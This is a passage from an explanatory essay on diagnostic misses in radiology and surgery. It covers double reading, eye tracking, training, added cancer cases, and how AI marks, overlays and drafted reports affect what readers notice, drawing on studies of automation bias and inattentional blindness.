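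In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers in the clinic and called back 20 percent of the healthy cases. If two such radiologists read every mammogram, their errors were unrelated, and either could call a woman back, together they would miss only 9 percent of the cancers (0.3 × 0.3) but call back 36 percent of the healthy women (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). In practice, two radiologists will often make the same mistakes, which would reduce both the benefit and the extra false alarms. Requiring both to agree before calling a woman back would also reduce false alarms, but could overrule the one who was right. Double reading also takes twice as much of radiologists' time, unless software does the second reading.

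### Showing readers where they looked

An eye tracker could show a radiologist where she looked for a long time but reported nothing, so that she would reconsider any nodule she had examined and wrongly dismissed. About 45 percent of the misses in the 1978 X-ray study were of this kind, so such feedback could prevent at most roughly that share. It would not help with nodules that she never looked at or passed over quickly.

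A system that flagged every unreported spot a radiologist looked at for more than a second would also flag many spots of healthy tissue. In the X-ray studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, 20 to 50 percent of readers' correct decisions to pass over normal tissue took more than a second. The radiologist would have to look at these spots again, and might now call some of them abnormal.

The feedback could instead show the radiologist where she hasn't looked. This seems better suited to CT, where search errors are more common. But radiologists in the study by Rubin and colleagues searched only about a quarter of the lung, so a map of the gaps would have covered the other three quarters. Searching those areas could still be worthwhile, since telling people to search longer eliminated 75 percent of the small-target misses in the experiments by Lago and colleagues. But it would take more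 time, and an instruction to keep looking might achieve much of the benefit without an eye tracker.

### Training

Training can make a finding less unexpected, so a radiologist who has learned to check for forgotten wires is more likely to look for one. But Hults and colleagues say that attention training tends to help only with the task and materials used in it, so the same radiologist may be no better at noticing a rubber snare.

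Two studies in their review tested broader training, though not on image readers. One was the study in which neurosurgeons had to say how many swabs remained in a wound. The 13 who had completed a mindfulness programme answered more accurately than the 15 who hadn't. But the published results don't show how many surgeons in either group noticed a swab, and after the first video they all knew what the experiment was about.

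The other study added problems, including a tube that didn't belong there and a wrongly set pump, to a simulation in which nursing students looked after a deteriorating patient. Students who trained with the added problems improved on some measures of situational awareness, but the researchers didn't report how many noticed each problem. Some students insisted there had been no unexpected tube until they saw it on video. They may remember this, but the study doesn't show that they would notice another unexpected problem.

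### Adding cases with disease

Radiologists may miss cancers partly because cancers are rare, so a clinic could try to reduce misses by mixing known cancers into the normal workload. Evans and colleagues added known cancers only to measure misses, and this raised the share of cancers to only about 1 percent. Nartker and colleagues note that an earlier laboratory attempt to reduce misses of rare targets by shifting people's criterion for reporting a target had limited success.

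A clinic would probably have to add many more cases. If three or four of every 1,000 patients have cancer, raising the share of mammograms showing cancer to 10 percent would mean adding about 108 mammograms with cancer per 1,000 patients, or 11 percent more reading. In the artificial baggage search, people still missed 16 percent of the targets at 10 percent prevalence.

Radiologists would probably also call back more healthy women. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the miss rate was 18 percentage points lower in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, than in the clinic, but the call-back rate for healthy cases was 7 points higher. If prevalence caused the whole difference and a clinic could reproduce it, radiologists would find about 0.6 more cancers and call back about 70 more healthy women for every 1,000 women screened. The increase in false alarms could be due to chance,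 but so few women have cancer that even a much smaller increase would add more false alarms than cancers found. The clinic would also have to add nearly as many cancer cases as it had patients, which would nearly double the number of cases to read.

Adding cases is even less practical for incidental findings because there are so many kinds. The laboratory reminders failed, which suggests that occasional marked examples wouldn't help. Unmarked cases might work better because radiologists would have to search for the abnormality, but finding a few planted rib fractures wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to notice a guidewire.

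## Reading images with computer marks and AI output

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software can act as a second reader by marking suspicious places on an image for a radiologist to inspect. Companies now usually sell it as AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane reports that the US regulator has cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology. He adds that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of CAD, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He partly blames how radiologists read alongside the software.

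Suppose software marks two possible nodules on a chest scan that also shows a breast mass. The marks give the radiologist a kind of finding to look for and two places to look. She checks both, searches the rest of the scan less thoroughly than she would without them, and is less prepared to notice anything that isn't a nodule. She may then miss the breast mass even if she looks straight at it. Researchers have good evidence that marks draw readers' eyes, mixed evidence that readers search the rest of the image less, and very little evidence about whether they then miss unexpected findings.

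*Automation bias* is a different error, in which a person accepts a computer's wrong output over their own evidence. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session who quickly signs off a mammogram as negative after the software marks nothing, and misses a small tumour. That software looks for breast cancer, so she has accepted its wrong answer. With the breast mass on the chest scan, she has no wrong answer to accept, because nodule software doesn't assess breasts. Better software would therefore prevent the error on the mammogram but not the one on the chest scan.

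### Surgeons with a guided view

The closest evidence on unexpected objects comes from surgery. In *augmented reality*, a computer draws information from scans over the surgeon's view of the patient. People in aviation and the military had noticed that such compelling displays can draw attention away from other things. *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the same happens to surgeons.

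In one experiment, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture, and the other 15 saw it with added outlines of internal structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The model also contained a stray screw and an optic nerve draped into the sinus, and the researchers mentioned neither.

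Twelve of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary picture noticed at least one of these, compared with one of the 15 with outlines. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The outlines helped surgeons steer more accurately but made them worse at noticing anything else.

Most of these surgeons reported the objects only in answer to specific questions. Only four of the 32 said yes when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Some who later said they had seen a screw may have been guessing, although guessing should not have favoured one display over the other.

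The nerve result is hard to interpret because the display outlined structures of that kind. Seven of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary picture noticed that the nerve was out of place, but none of the 15 with outlines did. Some of those 15 may have trusted the outline and not examined the nerve, which would be closer to automation bias than to inattentional blindness. The screw doesn't have this problem. Seven of the 17 surgeons with the ordinary picture noticed it, compared with one of the 15 with outlines.

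Hults and colleagues describe two similar experiments. In 2014, Dixon and colleagues showed all 50 participants navigation information, either on the camera picture or on a second monitor. The screw was noticed by 8 of the 25 who saw the information on the picture and 15 of the 25 who saw it on the second monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

Marcus and colleagues tested 50 medical students and junior doctors, who used a probe to find a bulging artery in a model head. Nine of the ten with no computer guidance noticed a stray surgical clip. In the three groups with different kinds of overlay, two, four and four out of ten noticed it. Four out of ten noticed it when the guidance was on a separate screen, so the misses can't all have come from an overlay covering the clip. Guidance of every kind made people faster, which left them less time to notice the clip. The groups were small,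 and the researchers don't explain in the published account how they decided who had noticed it.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the overlay in their experiment, in which surgeons counting instrument movements in a video usually missed a swab near the edge of the scene. Seven of 24 surgeons noticed the swab with no overlay, seven of 24 with a wireframe overlay and five of 25 with a solid one. The overlay also made almost no difference to how many noticed the suture.

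Their explanation is that augmented reality gave Dixon's surgeons more to do. Those surgeons had to keep the tracked probe in view of the system's camera while they steered, whereas the people watching the video had no equipment to manage. Another possible reason is that the surgeons watching the video could ignore the overlay, since neither watching nor counting movements required it, but Dixon's surgeons were using theirs to navigate.

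Radiologists reading marked images have no probe to manage, so if that extra work caused the misses, radiologists might not make them. But if following the guidance caused the misses, radiologists might make them too, because they would also be following marks to a target.

### Where readers look on a marked image

In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of untrained people as they searched noisy images for a target. People who had computer marks examined less of the image than people who didn't, and in one of the two experiments they missed unmarked targets more often.

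*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a later study of people searching for cancers with CAD, proposes that a mark leads people to search one area first and other areas less. The marks also seem to affect decisions. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when an incorrect mark was present, but the same laboratory found this effect in only some of its experiments.

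Two recent studies tracked radiologists' eye movements. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, both with and without AI support. Half the women had cancer. The software marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers themselves drew boxes on the X-rays and presented the boxes as AI output. They boxed 96 of the 120 abnormalities and left 24 unmarked. They also put false boxes on 12 of the X-rays with an unmarked abnormality and on 12 of the 60 normal X-rays.

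| Change when readers had marks | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | 29.4 to 30.8 seconds (no reliable change) | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time spent looking at the abnormality | 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Time before first looking at the abnormality | 3.4 to 3.8 seconds (no reliable change) | 1.3 seconds shorter |
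| Share of the breast or lungs covered | 11.1% to 9.5% | 10.5 percentage points higher |

Readers in both studies looked at the abnormality for longer when they had marks, and the chest X-ray readers also found it sooner. The boxes on the X-rays were there from the start, but the mammogram readers switched their marks on while reading, according to a figure caption in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). This may be why the marks did not speed up the mammogram readers' first look at the abnormality.

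The two studies found opposite changes in coverage of the rest of the image. Coverage fell by about a seventh on mammograms, as we would expect if marks narrow the search, but rose on chest X-rays. The percentages aren't comparable, because Gommers and colleagues counted everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted everything within about 1.1 degrees of the path the eyes followed.

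The increase on chest X-rays is the weaker result. All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may just have been more thorough the first time. The eye-movement analysis also covered only the 96 X-rays with a correct box, so it can't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched X-rays with no box or with a box in the wrong place.

The decrease on mammograms may be fairly harmless. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists covered more of the breast before they switched the marks on than afterwards, so they had apparently done much of their general search by then. The summary also reports no significant difference in how their misses divided into search, recognition and decision errors. If the marks had left large areas unsearched, search errors should have become more common.

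With AI, the mammogram readers missed 115 cancers in 900 readings of cancer cases, compared with 165 without it, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their ability to separate cancers from healthy cases across all criteria did improve reliably. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe points out that the software alone did better than the readers using it, so they could have relied on it more.

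Diagnostic Imaging (2025) cautions that the high share of cancers may have affected the radiologists' search. They read the same cases with and without AI, so prevalence alone can't explain why coverage fell with AI. But where nearly every woman is healthy, radiologists might search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly than they did in this study.

### Cancers and nodules that the software does not mark

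An average over all cancers can hide what happens to the few that the software fails to mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined those cancers separately. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy cases.

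The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 undetected cancers fell from 71 percent (ten cancers) without AI to 39 percent (five or six) with it. The readers could evidently see most of these cancers, so the images alone don't explain the misses.

The readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), say that readers put less effort into the search and paused less often, which left cancers undetected. But a drop of about 6 percent in fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancers. They may have looked at some and dismissed them because they were unmarked.

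Readers called back fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, although automation bias should also have made them call back more. Their median specificity, the share of these women they correctly passed as healthy, rose from 21 to 39 percent. Readers may have trusted the absence of a mark but double-checked the marks they saw. Or they may have become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would reduce both detection of the unmarked cancers and false alarms. All readers did the rounds in the same order, so the order doesn't help to separate these explanations.

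Taib and colleagues recommend that companies set their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But lowering the threshold for marking usually produces more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The researchers say that the number of marks should not increase.

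The boxes affected the three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' X-ray study very differently. The published totals imply that, of the 24 unmarked abnormalities, one radiologist found 16 without boxes but only two with them. The other two found slightly more with boxes, going from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 13. The radiologist who found only two gave the same answer as the boxes on 95 percent of the X-rays and was by far the fastest of the three. A reader who saw only the combined figures might wrongly conclude that all three did moderately worse with boxes.

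Pesapane recommends that radiologists read the image before they see the AI output, which might protect them from its errors. His own experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives this only limited support. When radiologists saw a deliberately wrong AI recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they read the image first, they changed a correct first impression to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180. These two errors aren't identical, so the similar rates don't prove that the order is irrelevant. Reading first also has an advantage for unexpected findings, because the radiologist searches the image at least once with no marks to follow.

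In MASAI, a randomised screening trial described by Conti and colleagues, readers looked at each mammogram first without marks and then with any marks the software had made. The software also decided which mammograms needed two readers. Readers detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the group with standard double reading. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

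These results are compatible with radiologists finding far fewer of the unmarked cancers, if unmarked cancers are uncommon. Suppose the software marks 90 percent of cancers and radiologists find 32 percentage points fewer of the rest. They would still find as many cancers overall if the marks helped them find only 3.6 percentage points more of the marked ones. Gommers similarly told RSNA that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low, since several studies have found the software as accurate as radiologists. That reasoning works for breast cancer, which the software looks for, but not for an abnormality that the software never assesses, because every case of it is unmarked.

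### An unexpected object on a marked scan

In these studies, readers missed breast cancers and lung nodules, which they were looking for and the software was supposed to mark. These misses are evidence of automation bias or of a stricter criterion for reporting a finding. None of the 14 medical studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed tested whether image readers using AI marks would notice an unexpected object, and neither did the three eye-tracking studies of radiologists. The claim that marks make radiologists miss unexpected findings therefore rests on the studies of surgical displays and on laboratory work on attentional set, in which people often miss objects unlike those they are tracking.

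That evidence makes the claim plausible, but marks could also have the opposite effect. A radiologist who trusts the software to find nodules might have more time and attention for the rest of the scan. The mammogram readers showed no sign of this, since they took about as long with AI as without it and covered less of the breast. But they were looking only for breast cancer, and the chest X-ray readers had no reason to look elsewhere either, because they were told to assess only the lungs.

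Marks might also make little difference to a search that is already narrow. The radiologists who missed the gorilla and the breast mass had been told to look for nodules, and they had no marks. Marks could hardly make the gorilla much less noticeable, since so few radiologists reported it without them.

The breast mass would be a better test because 34 percent of radiologists reported it without marks. Researchers could show two groups the same scan, with the nodules correctly marked for only one group, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. They would need about 100 radiologists in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 34 to 17 percent. They would also need to track the radiologists' eyes, since the argument is that readers miss the mass even when they look at it. A third group, told to report anything abnormal as in ordinary clinical practice, would show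 whether marks narrow a search that starts out broad.

### Checking a drafted report

AI can also draft a report for the radiologist to check and sign. A draft could narrow her attention more than a few marks do, because it gives her a list of statements to verify and seems to cover the whole image.

The radiologist can check the image for a nodule mentioned in the draft and delete the sentence if the nodule isn't there, but if the draft omits a guidewire, she has no sentence to check. She will find the wire only if she searches the image as though she had no draft, or already knows that a complete report should mention wires and tubes. The task resembles noticing the missing collarbone on the chest X-ray, except that the guidewire is visible in the image and missing from the text.

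Conti and colleagues describe a related bias called *satisfaction of report*, in which a radiologist accepts a previous report without reassessing the image independently. They classify AI's influence on this bias as theoretical.

An experiment using radiology reports written in the ordinary way shows that doctors can overlook a strange sentence. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 doctors, none of them radiologists, four typical reports and 12 minutes to read them. The doctors had to describe any abnormalities, say how serious they were and suggest what to do next. One report contained an extra sentence between two statements about the patient's bones. For 44 of the doctors, it was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who* about not blinking. For the other 46, it said that the pupils were equal, round and reactive to light, which is an eye examination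 result and doesn't belong in a report about the bones on a scan.

Thirty-three of the 44 doctors (75 percent) remarked on the television quotation, but only ten of the 46 (22 percent) did so on the pupils. Senior doctors did not do reliably better than residents. People who knew about the inserted sentence and looked for it found it easily.

The gap partly reflects what doctors thought worth writing down. Kates and colleagues asked about abnormalities but never asked directly whether anything was out of place. A doctor could have noticed the sentence about normal pupils, recognised it as a harmless mistake and left it out because normal pupils are not an abnormality. A warning about blinking is so strange that most people would comment on it. Only one participant said they would contact the radiology department about the sentence.

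Still, the result suggests that an error written in ordinary medical language is easier to miss than an obvious absurdity. This would matter for AI drafts if their mistakes read like normal report sentences. The experiment can't show how often radiologists would miss such mistakes, because its participants had no images to compare with the text and were not responsible for correcting it. It also tested an added sentence and didn't measure omissions, which are probably harder to catch because even a careful reader of the text has nothing to notice.

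A direct test would be to delete a real finding from a draft report and ask radiologists to correct the draft with the images in front of them. A second group would need to report the same images from scratch, because radiologists would miss some of these findings even without a draft. The difference in how often the two groups miss the deleted findings would show the effect of the draft. The deletions should include both incidental findings and findings that answer the clinical question, since a radiologist is likely to check for the latter whatever the draft contains.

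Pesapane's advice to read the image first applies here too. A radiologist who has noted her own findings can compare them with the draft and see which ones it omits. She would still miss anything that neither she nor the software found.

### Software that looks for what the reader does not

AI can also widen a search if it looks for findings outside the clinical question. Wang and colleagues built software to find abnormal adrenal glands, which chest scan reports often leave out. It detected 82 percent of all abnormal glands at one hospital and 96 percent at the other.

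The software first uses a neural network to find the two adrenal glands in the full scan. It then cuts out a small box around each gland, and a second network estimates the probability that the gland is abnormal. The software does this on every scan, whatever the reason for the examination, and finding a lung nodule does not change how it assesses the adrenal glands.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
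|---|---|---|
| Abnormal glands | 78 | 138 |
| Mentioned in the original report | 32 | 14 |
| Detected by the software | 64 | 133 |
| Normal glands wrongly flagged by the software | about 46 of 7,247 | about 14 of 1,407 |

The software would add less if it missed the same glands as the radiologists. By Wang and colleagues' totals, it could even then have caught most of the omissions at either hospital. At the first hospital, the reports left out 46 abnormal glands and the software missed 14. Even if all 14 were among the 46, the software would have flagged the other 32, or 70 percent of the omissions. At the second hospital, it would have flagged at least 119 of 124, or 96 percent.

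Readers and software probably miss some of the same abnormalities, because subtle ones can be hard for both to detect. Wang and colleagues show one gland with a slight local enlargement that the software classed as normal, and a busy radiologist could easily miss it too.

The software would also have produced false alarms. At the first hospital, it wrongly flagged about one gland for every 80 patients, and about four in ten of its flags were false. At the second, where abnormal glands were much more common, only about one in ten flags were false. A radiologist could dismiss many of the false flags by looking at the gland, but Wang and colleagues didn't test how well radiologists would do this. They ran the software on old scans and compared its output with existing reports.

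Even a correct flag would not always benefit the patient. If a radiologist had seen a gland and left it out of her report as unimportant, the flag would give her no new information. But a flag on a gland she never looked at could lead her to report a tumour she would otherwise have missed.

The software covers only the findings its developers chose. Once it crops the scan to a box around an adrenal gland, nothing outside the box affects the result, so it would not flag a breast mass or a forgotten guidewire on the same scan. A hospital could add programs for other findings, but each would add false alarms and marks to check, and someone would have to think of each finding in advance.

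Radiologists still have to look for abnormalities that no program detects, but some proposals would have them view fewer images. In his editorial, Wolfe suggests that software could save time by identifying a quarter or a third of screening cases as ones clinicians don't need to view. This might do little harm with mammograms, where cancer is nearly always the only question, but nobody would check the skipped chest scans for anything the software wasn't built to detect.
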